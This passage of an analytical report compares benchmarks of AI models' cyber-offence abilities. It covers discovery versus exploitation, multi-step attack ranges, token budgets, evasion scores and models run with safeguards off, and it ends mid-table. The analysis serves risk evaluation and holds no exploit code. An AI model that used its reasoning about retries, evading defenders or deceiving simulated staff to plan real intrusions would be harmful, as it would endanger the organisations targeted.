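Most real software ships with protections that make flaws harder to exploit, such as randomizing where code and data sit in memory so that an attacker can't predict their locations. ExploitBench leaves these protections on. CyberBinGym and ExploitGym switch off many of them in their main results, then measure how much difference the protections make.

Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, this time with standard protections. GPT-5.6 still recovered the flaw in 15 but exploited only 2. The protections seem to mainly hinder execution.

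The fall from 20 to 2 exaggerates their effect, however, because GPT-5.6's successes were unreliable. The rates from the repeated attempts imply that, over three runs of 20 tasks, it exploited three tasks once, two tasks twice and none all three times. Based on those few cases, a new run on a task it had just exploited would succeed about 29% of the time, so rerunning the 20 successes with nothing changed might have produced about 6 exploits. Wijayadi and colleagues also caution that variation between runs accounts for some of the drop.

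ExploitGym has larger numbers. With protections on, Mythos Preview repeated 45 of its 157 successes, GPT-5.5 repeated 21 of 120 and GPT-5.4 repeated 3 of 54. The four weaker models had 38 successes combined and repeated none. Wang and colleagues also reran only the successes, so some of this decline is bad luck on the second try. Luck alone wouldn't explain why the strongest model repeated 29% of its successes and the weakest repeated none. Protections seem to stop weak attackers almost completely and strong ones only part of the time. Astra's later result on ExploitBench came with V8's protections in place.

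None of these scores is a success rate against real targets. Lee and Brumley point out that a real attacker also has to turn the exploit into something deployable and make it work on machines whose exact software version is uncertain.

### Did discovery improve as much?

Execution scores rose steeply in 2026. It is harder to establish whether models also became much better at finding flaws, partly because scores on the available tests were at or near the maximum.

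CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of its flaw. When the benchmark appeared, the best score was about 20%. In June 2026, Neowin reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI built for security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber was about 4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on CyberGym and almost 14 points ahead on ExploitGym.

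Such bunching is a sign of saturation, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. The highest achievable score on CyberGym is below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It also suspects that the instructions don't make it clear enough that only the described flaw counts. If any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. Anthropic dropped the test in July.

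Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview in June treated the two stages separately. For execution, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into an index, the Cyber-ECI. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some commentators had considered the two models equal because, Epoch AI found, they had either compared scores on nearly saturated tests or used results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

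Epoch AI had no unsaturated public benchmark for discovery to put into an index, so it used indirect evidence. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure widely used software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded its 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The increase could reflect a model that is much better at discovery, more searching, or both. Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and organisations that search far more code will find more flaws even if the model is no better at searching.

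The curl project, which maintains a very widely used program for transferring data, is a counterexample. Other AI tools had reportedly searched its code before Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview reported five problems, but only one was a real flaw, of low severity, and the other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding issues than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found. That may be right, but curl's code is so heavily checked that there may have been hardly anything left to find, and one project is too little evidence to tell.

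Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. Epoch AI expected the practical gain in discovery to come mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

Anthropic's later tests suggest the same thing. In one, a model gets about 830 entry points into open-source projects, with no hints, and must find a flaw and exploit it as fully as it can. Anthropic counts any crash as finding a flaw.

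| Model | Caused at least a crash | Took full control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets |

The three models had similar discovery scores, but the number of complete exploits they produced varied fourfold. The similar scores could mean that the models are equally good at finding flaws, or that about 80% is the highest possible score on this set.

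Discovery had certainly risen shortly before, as Opus 5 had a higher crash rate than either figure published for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 system card gives 38.5% for Opus 4.8, while Epoch AI quotes 61.5% from an earlier Anthropic document. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 failed.

Anthropic's Firefox test shows very little about discovery, because it gives the models the crashes. Even partial credit requires some control over the program, which this report counts as partial execution. Anthropic nonetheless reads the test as further evidence that Opus 5 nearly equals Mythos 5 at finding flaws, because the two models earned at least partial credit in similar shares of runs (87.2% and 90.0%).

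OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained specially for security work, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was built from. The results don't clearly show that this training improved execution alone. On the two tests of execution, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym but worse on ExploitBench under the usual 300-turn limit. It also did worse on an internal test of finding and reporting flaws, though OpenAI thinks this was because its written reports were shorter. On another internal test, of finding new flaws and judging their severity, it beat Sol.

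## Tests in which finding the flaw is the harder part

In the tests described so far, models usually found a flaw more often than they exploited it. In other tests, models achieve little on their own but do well once told where the flaw is. This result came first and led several groups of researchers to conclude that discovery was the limiting factor for AI attackers.

### With and without a description

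The idea goes back to a small experiment in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which tested a simple agent built around GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in websites, container software and Python packages. The agent exploited 13 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

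Discovery explains only part of that drop. Even without a description, the agent identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases. If it had exploited those five at its usual rate, it would have succeeded about four times instead of once:

5 × 0.87 ≈ 4.3

So either the descriptions also helped with execution, or the agent's own idea of the flaw was often too vague to act on. The agent took about 21 actions per run without a description and 24 with one, so it didn't make up for the missing description by searching longer.

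Later results on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web applications with known flaws, are very different. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, lists the best scores from March 2025 as 12.5% with a description of the flaw and 10% without one. The description made little difference because the agents mostly failed either way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report on a coding model from February 2026, reports a score of 90% without a description or the source code.

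That 90% score is probably a little too high. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, and its own experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. It also used version 1.0 of the benchmark, and auditors have found problems with the validity of the original design. But these problems would have to be very large to bring the score near 7%. Models now also find previously unrecorded flaws, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one in a widely used database server.

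### Four levels of information

A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays to outsiders who report a flaw in its software. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, took 40 bounties, worth between $10 and $30,485, from 25 real software systems and made three tasks out of each:

- Detect: the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, but no hint about the flaw. It must find a flaw and write an exploit that works on the current version and fails on a repaired one.
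- Exploit: the agent gets the details of one flaw and must write an exploit that achieves a stated goal.
- Patch: the agent gets the details of one flaw and must repair it without breaking the rest of the system.

The detect task also requires a working exploit, so it is closer to an end-to-end test than to a test of discovery alone. Agents had up to three attempts at each task. Some agents ran in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools (Claude Code and Codex CLI), and others ran in a simpler setup that Zhang and colleagues built.

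| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple setup with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple setup with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

These scores are outdated, since the models are from the first half of 2025. In the simple setup, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 of the 40 flaws when it had the full report and 2 when it had no information about them. All eight agents in the study scored at most 12.5% on detection and at least 32.5% on exploitation. Zhang and colleagues concluded that finding unknown flaws remained hard, while agents were already strong at exploiting and patching known ones.

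Zhang and colleagues also tested two levels of help between the detect and exploit tasks. At the first, the agent learned the general category of the weakness, such as a missing permission check. At the second, it also got the title of the bounty report. Scores rose with the amount of information. The category alone raised the eight agents' total bounties from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, and Zhang and colleagues compare this hint to spending more computation on the search. An attacker without a hint could partly make up for it by paying for an agent to try one category after another.

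An agent given the full report also gets help with execution, because bounty reports normally include steps for reproducing the problem, though these are often unclear or incomplete. The 67.5% may therefore overstate how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have done if it had known only where the flaw was, and some of the gap between the two tasks comes from that help.

### Programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, so a flaw in it can let an attacker take the money directly. In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test built from 120 serious flaws that human auditors had found in such contracts. In detect mode, an AI agent reads the code and reports every flaw it can find. In patch mode, it repairs the code, and in exploit mode, it tries to drain contracts on a private test blockchain.

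According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best scores on EVMbench were 45.6% for detection (Claude Opus 4.6), 41.5% for patching and 72% for exploitation (both GPT-5.3-Codex). OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives slightly different figures, with 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0%. The benchmark's designers concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

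The three scores are weak evidence for that, because the modes use different sets of flaws. Detect mode covers all 120, but exploit mode covers only 24 of them. Agents in exploit mode must also find the flaw themselves, so it is surprising that they scored higher there than in detect mode. OpenAI's explanation is that an agent in exploit mode has a clear goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, whereas in detect mode agents sometimes stop after finding one problem. If that is right, agents missed some flaws because they stopped early, which wouldn't matter to an attacker who needs only one.

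The hint experiments are better evidence, since they keep the flaws the same and change only what the agent knows. Once GPT-5.2 was aware of which mechanism was broken, it patched 90.2% of the flaws, and the designers attributed most of the difficulty of patching to finding the flaw in a large codebase. The same kind of hint did less for exploitation:

| What GPT-5.2 knew | Exploit score |
|---|---|
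| No hints | 62.5% |
| Which mechanism was broken | 76.4% |
| Which mechanism was broken, plus hints about the grading | 95.8% |

Knowing the flaw added about 14 points, and the hints about grading then added another 19. A model that fails because it can't find the flaw should gain most from learning what it is, but more than half of the gain here came from the grading hints. The split might be different if the hints had come in the other order.

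### A second look at EVMbench

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) soon challenged the conclusion about discovery in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They repeated the detect and exploit tests in late February and early March with more combinations of model and agent software. The best detection score barely changed, at 47.5%, but the best exploit score fell from 72.2% to 61.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex, the earlier leader on the exploit test, scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Peng and colleagues ran most combinations only once, on just 24 flaws, so chance may account for some of the drop. Even so, exploit scores that vary this much between tests are a poor basis for ranking the stages.

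The next tests used 22 real thefts from smart contracts, all of which happened after the tested models were released. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could count towards its score (65%). In the exploitation test, five agents each had six hours per incident to produce a profitable attack on a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft, and all 110 attempts failed. Agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, gave up after failed transactions, or could not put the necessary steps together.

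Peng and colleagues argue that this directly contradicts the claim that discovery is the bottleneck. For these agents and these contracts, execution was the bigger obstacle. It is unlikely that every failure was a failure to find the flaw, even though the exploit task didn't name it. In the separate detection runs, four of the five agents identified the flaw 46 times between them. If they noticed it even half as often while attempting the thefts, they failed at execution more than 20 times in a row.

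Agents have done better on SCONE-bench, an earlier test from Anthropic that also asks them to find a flaw in a real contract and exploit it, so the zero should not be read as a general limit. CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts that attackers had robbed after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned of them in training. These models are no newer than the ones Peng and colleagues tested. SCONE-bench counts the best of eight attempts, which may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 100% on the same benchmark, based on Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested.

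*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger test than EVMbench and used 541 real attacks on contracts. The scores for the three tasks ranked in the same order as on EVMbench, but exploitation had a much smaller lead. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on exploitation, 37.5% on detection and 23.4% on patching. The exploitation score is the average share of the real attacker's profit that the agent managed to take. For exploitation, the agent was told the type of flaw and the function that contained it, but GPT-5.5 still scored only six points higher than on detection. Patching was the hardest of the three tasks, although the agent also received a record of the original attack.

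### Searching without a description

The largest of these tests, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary software. It uses 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects and compares two settings. In the patch-only setting, the agent gets a trigger for the flaw and a log of the crash, and has to repair the code. In the end-to-end setting, it gets only the project, and must find a flaw, produce a trigger and write a repair that stops the crash without breaking the program. The agent normally had up to 90 minutes and $10 per task.

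| Model | Patched when given a trigger | Triggered a flaw unaided | Triggered and patched a flaw | Also fixed the flaw on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Nearly all the failures happen before the agent has a trigger. Once GPT-5.4 triggered a flaw, it patched it 97% of the time (65.9 / 67.9), a higher rate than for flaws that came with a trigger. Probably either the flaws a model finds by itself are easier to repair than average, or the model understands them better by then. Shi and colleagues call discovery the primary bottleneck, and these results support that claim for finding and repairing flaws.

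The CyberGym-E2E results don't show that discovery is harder than exploitation, because none of the tasks requires an exploit that would benefit an attacker. "End-to-end" in the name means from searching for a flaw to repairing it, which is the sequence a defender follows. An attacker who had the input that triggers the flaw would still have to complete the execution stage.

The discovery score also depends heavily on which flaws count. GPT-5.4 found and fixed some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but fixed the one on record in only 22.2%. As with ExploitGym, the wider count is closer to what matters to an attacker. Shi and colleagues also describe a typical successful run as starting with the agent reading a description of the flaw, though this setting is supposed to supply none. If the agents did receive some descriptions, the discovery scores are too high.

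Earlier models did far worse at finding flaws. On the first 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 patched 82.3% of flaws when it had a trigger, but found and patched only 19.2% unaided. GPT-5.2-Codex triggered a flaw in 30.2% of those tasks. The task sets differ, so GPT-5.4's 67.9% isn't exactly comparable, but the gap between results with a trigger and without one is much smaller than it was.

### Why the harder stage changes

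Either discovery or execution can be the harder stage. The estimates here assume that the flaws a model finds are about as easy to exploit as the ones a tester supplies. In BountyBench's simple setup, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 5% on detection and 67.5% on exploitation, so it would have found about 7% of the flaws (0.05 / 0.675). Perfect exploit-writing would have raised its detect score only to 7%, while perfect discovery would have raised it to 67.5%. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 recovered 88% of flaws and exploited 20%. Perfect discovery would add about 3 percentage points to its exploitation rate, while perfect execution would add 68.

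The type of target probably accounts for much of this. One of the BountyBench systems, Lunary, failed to check whether a user was allowed to delete a project. Finding that omission takes a careful reading of the code, but exploiting it takes little more than an ordinary delete request. By contrast, an attacker who triggers a memory error in a browser engine is still several difficult steps away from control. Some smart contracts have a missing check that an agent can exploit almost at once. Exploiting others requires a sequence of transactions across several contracts, which defeated the agents in Peng and colleagues' incidents.

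Discovery gets harder as the amount of code grows. The median project in CyberGym-E2E has 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines in one file. A larger budget helps with such a search. Removing the $10 limit raised the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 triggered flaws from 39.7% to 66.3%, but raised its patch-only score by less than two points. A low discovery score may therefore mean only that the budget was too small. Testers can also inflate the score by narrowing the search, as CyberBinGym does by supplying the repaired version.

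It also matters whether the agent can tell that it has succeeded. In CyberChainBench, agents could test an exploit repeatedly against a copy of the blockchain, and their best attempt within 30 minutes counted. They had no such check for detection, where their answer had to match both the recorded type of flaw and the recorded function. GPT-5.5 got the type right 56.4% of the time and the function 50.8%, but got both right only 37.5% of the time. Some of the errors in type confused overlapping categories, so an agent could understand a flaw and still fail at "discovery" because it picked the wrong label.

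A strict check can make patching look hard in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked the attack in 98.9% of CyberChainBench's cases, but only 1.1% also kept the contract working for legitimate users. If Huang and colleagues had checked only whether the attack failed, patching would have looked like the easiest task for this model.

The reruns of CyberBinGym and ExploitGym showed that protections on the target mostly make execution harder. A blockchain is far more predictable than a program with randomised memory, because the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result. An agent can therefore rehearse an attack on a copy of the chain and expect the same result on the real one, as long as nothing there has changed.

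Results also depend on which flaws a test includes. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working exploit for each of their 40 bounties, so a perfect agent could score 100%. In ExploitGym, a perfect agent might score only about 65%, so execution would look harder there even if the two sets of flaws were otherwise equally difficult. Descriptions of the flaws also vary in value. They raised GPT-4's success rate by 80 points in 2024 but made almost no difference in CyberBinGym.

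A model can also learn the answer to a task from its training data, which may help with discovery more than execution. In CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3% on attacks from before its training data ended and 20.9% on later ones. Its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that public write-ups of old attacks often name the flaw, which is all that detection requires, while an exploit still requires new code. The later attacks may instead have been harder to recognise, and Shi and colleagues found no statistically clear difference of this kind in CyberGym-E2E. But if Huang and colleagues are right, tests built from well-known flaws make discovery look easier than it would be on new code.

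## Carrying an attack from start to finish

Even the top tier of ExploitBench ends with control of a single program. An attacker who wants to take over a company's network has to get from that program to other machines. The whole intrusion can take dozens of steps, so a model can be good at each one and still rarely complete them all.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose an attack has n steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, no matter how the earlier steps went. Then

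P(whole attack) = pⁿ

A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time finishes about 38% of 32-step attacks (0.97³² ≈ 0.38), while one that succeeds 90% of the time finishes about 3%. Testing the steps one at a time would show two strong models only seven percentage points apart, but the better one would complete an attack about eleven times as often.

### Retries, detours and accumulated mistakes

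Real attacks don't follow this formula closely, because an agent that fails at a step can usually try again. Give the 90% model two tries at each step, and assume that its second try is as good as its first. It then fails a step only 1% of the time, and

0.99³² ≈ 0.72

so its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. A third try would raise it to 97%. In practice the second try is probably worse than the first, since whatever defeated the model once may defeat it again.

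The agent may also find another route. If it has two unrelated 32-step routes, each with a 38% chance of success, it has a 61% chance of finishing at least one. Sometimes it can skip steps. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target.

But a long attack can also go worse than the formula predicts, because mistakes accumulate. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a test of multi-step attacks, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or fix problems they caused themselves. Some lose track of the situation or make plans that lead to dead ends. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks miss such failures "and therefore underestimate operational risk". This seems backwards, since a test that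 misses a model's failures would overstate the risk.

As with two stages, multiplying the scores can err in either direction, so evaluators have to run the whole attack.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones for this purpose. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test getting in from outside.

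In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

These figures allow a rough check of the formula. If all steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30% of its attacks would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and its failed runs would stop after 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs got further than that:

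(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 18

Seven runs are too few to rule out luck, but the pattern suggests that the model got through the early steps fairly reliably and then reached a few that were much harder. An average success rate per step would hide this difference.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could easily produce a difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten runs. If the improvement is real, it may reflect only a small change in skill, because under the formula, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the rate of completed attacks.

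The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This range centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before. The April version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the network's ordinary IT systems, so AISI cautioned that its failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

### Near-perfect scores on isolated tasks

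AISI also has a suite of narrow tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the tasks AISI rates as expert level. In the later round of tests, it completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that these take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI lifted a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

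GPT-5.5 nonetheless finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. The range is longer than the narrow tasks, and success at one point depends on what the model did and learned at others. The narrow tasks already combine discovery with execution, so the gap can't be explained by an inability to connect those two stages on a single system.

Comparisons between models with similar scores on the narrow tasks show the same thing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and kept pace with it on the range until GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11.

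AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has many narrow tasks and only a few ranges. It also points out that a model's progress through a range doesn't show why it stalled. The model may have lacked the skill for that step, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan. A missing skill would be a failure at one stage. If the model couldn't sustain the plan, though, some part of the attack would belong to no stage, and no stage score could measure it.

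### What a larger budget buys

All these results depend on how many tokens the model may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per run on the ranges but only 2.5 million per task in the narrow suite's time trials, which measure the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. AISI keeps that limit low so it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate this length. With the limit in place, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

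McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the token budget directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, twenty times the limit in AISI's time trials. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The threshold for "improving" was low: at the pace of the last doubling of the budget, a tenfold increase had to add at least one percentage point.

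The other two models had levelled off on The Last Ones, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have completed all the steps it could. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score that was still below the maximum, so in this setup more tokens alone would probably not have made its failed runs succeed. AISI was more optimistic in its own posts, expecting further gains beyond 100 million tokens, although its April post concerned the older version.

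A token limit partly limits retries, so it can greatly change the success rate of a long attack. In the invented example, the same model finished 3% of its attacks with one try per step and 72% with two. An evaluator who sets a low token limit could report 3%, while a patient attacker would get something closer to 72%.

McFadyen and colleagues also separated how many tasks a model can solve from how consistently it solves them. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models had more tasks within reach and solved them more consistently. Consistency matters less in a test that credits one success in several tries, but it determines p in the formula for a long chain.

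An attacker could also spend the same money on many short runs instead of one long one. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would cover about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs wouldn't help much if they all stalled at the same step. In tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model's work builds up in a persistent environment, as it does in an attack on a network.

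### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately built a weak path into the network for models to find, which a real company wouldn't do. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range with no planted weakness. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to test whether a model could both discover and exploit a route through a company network. The Zero Energy score therefore covers discovery and execution together.

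AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
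| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

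Sol's failure is informative because The Decoder had reported that Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones. A model can therefore follow a planted route almost to the end, yet fail to reach the end of a network without one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the new range also had stronger security controls, so Sol may have failed to find a route, or found one that it couldn't follow.

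The Astra models' successes are easier to interpret, because a model that finishes must have managed both discovery and execution. According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%. However, all the runs used the same network, so they are better evidence of reliability than of how the models would do elsewhere.

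AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user of the public version could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The task may therefore have been easier than AISI intended.

The missing defenders matter most for retries. Take the invented model with a 90% success rate per step and let it retry as often as it likes. With nobody watching, it always finishes eventually. Now suppose each failed try has a one-in-five chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. The model then gets through each step with probability

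0.9 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.978

and completes only about half of its 32-step attacks. If each failure has an even chance of raising the alarm, it completes about 18%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also took more than 15 hours, which would give a security team some time to notice.

Tests with active defences are still uncommon, and RAND argues that evaluators need more of them. One example is *AgentCyberRange*, an open set of ranges from June 2026. The agents tested there bypassed some defences on the machines they attacked, but they left warning signs when under pressure from defenders. They also struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and their results varied a lot from run to run.

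### Isolated skills, scenarios and real systems

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, uses three test suites that separate some of these abilities. Its Atomic Challenges test isolated skills, CyScenarioBench tests multi-step attacks in simulated organisations, and FrontierCyber tests attacks on current, real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on all three. The FrontierCyber figures are the share of 226 challenges that each model solved, and the figures for the other two suites are average success rates.

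| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |

Sol was already close to the maximum on two of the three isolated skills, which left little room for improvement, but it succeeded in only about a quarter of its attempts at the multi-step scenarios. Astra gained 32 points on the scenarios and at most 15 on any isolated skill. Someone who looked only at the isolated scores would have missed most of the improvement.

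Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' scores on its hard isolated tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn of that year.

The number of steps may not be the only reason the scenario scores are lower. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that react to the attacker, as well as simulated employees whom the model may have to deceive. A model might fail there because it got caught, even if it could have completed every technical step. Of the skills tested in isolation, Astra scored lowest on evasion (avoiding detection) and hardly improved on it. Zero Energy had no security team to hide from, so Astra's perfect record there doesn't depend much on evasion.

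Irregular treats holding an attack together as a skill of its own. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a way to rate how hard a scenario is, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, based on the level of human skill it demands. Raters score each of the n steps (s₁, s₂ and so on) and give the whole scenario one extra score for planning and coordination (orch). The total is

SOLVE+ = orch / 5 + ln(Σ eˢⁱ − (n − 1))

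Difficulty rises roughly exponentially with each point on the scale, so the hardest step has the largest influence on the total, but the easier steps still add to it. Irregular applied the formula to a ten-step operation modelled on APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4 (easy), but the whole operation scored 5.4 (medium). Coordination contributed about 0.8 of the two extra points, and the other steps contributed the rest. This split is approximate because the weight on coordination is only Irregular's current best estimate.

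Irregular's *FrontierCyber* is the closest of the three suites to real conditions. The paper explains that a newly found flaw may be useless in an actual attack, for instance because the flawed code doesn't run in the system as installed. The suite therefore gives the model a concrete goal on a real system, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Some challenges require a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one.

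Human predictions of difficulty didn't match the models' results very well. Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular had labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so it solved some hard challenges while still failing most of the easy ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Only the top label, "elite", matched the results, since neither model solved any of those challenges.

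The results from AISI and Irregular point to different answers on whether GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's "critical" level. A model can reach that level either by developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy bears mainly on the second, and Constantin reports that AISI sees its results as support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Irregular, however, concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

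Both findings can be correct if the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many cyber defence best practices, but it was a single network with no one responding to the attack. Irregular's elite challenges are goals on real products, and success on a simulated network doesn't guarantee success against those.

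## Whether scores on one stage predict scores on another

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, while a set of multiple-choice questions costs very little to run. If a cheap early score predicted an expensive later one, evaluators could skip much of that work. But "predict" can mean at least three things here:

- Correlation across models: whether the models that score higher on discovery also score higher on execution. Each model is one data point.
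- Correlation across tasks: whether the flaws that one model finds are also the flaws it can exploit. Each flaw is one data point.
- Prediction of a level: how high a model's execution score will be, given its discovery score.

Take five invented models, each tested on 100 flaws at each stage:

| Model | Discovery | Execution when supplied with the flaw |
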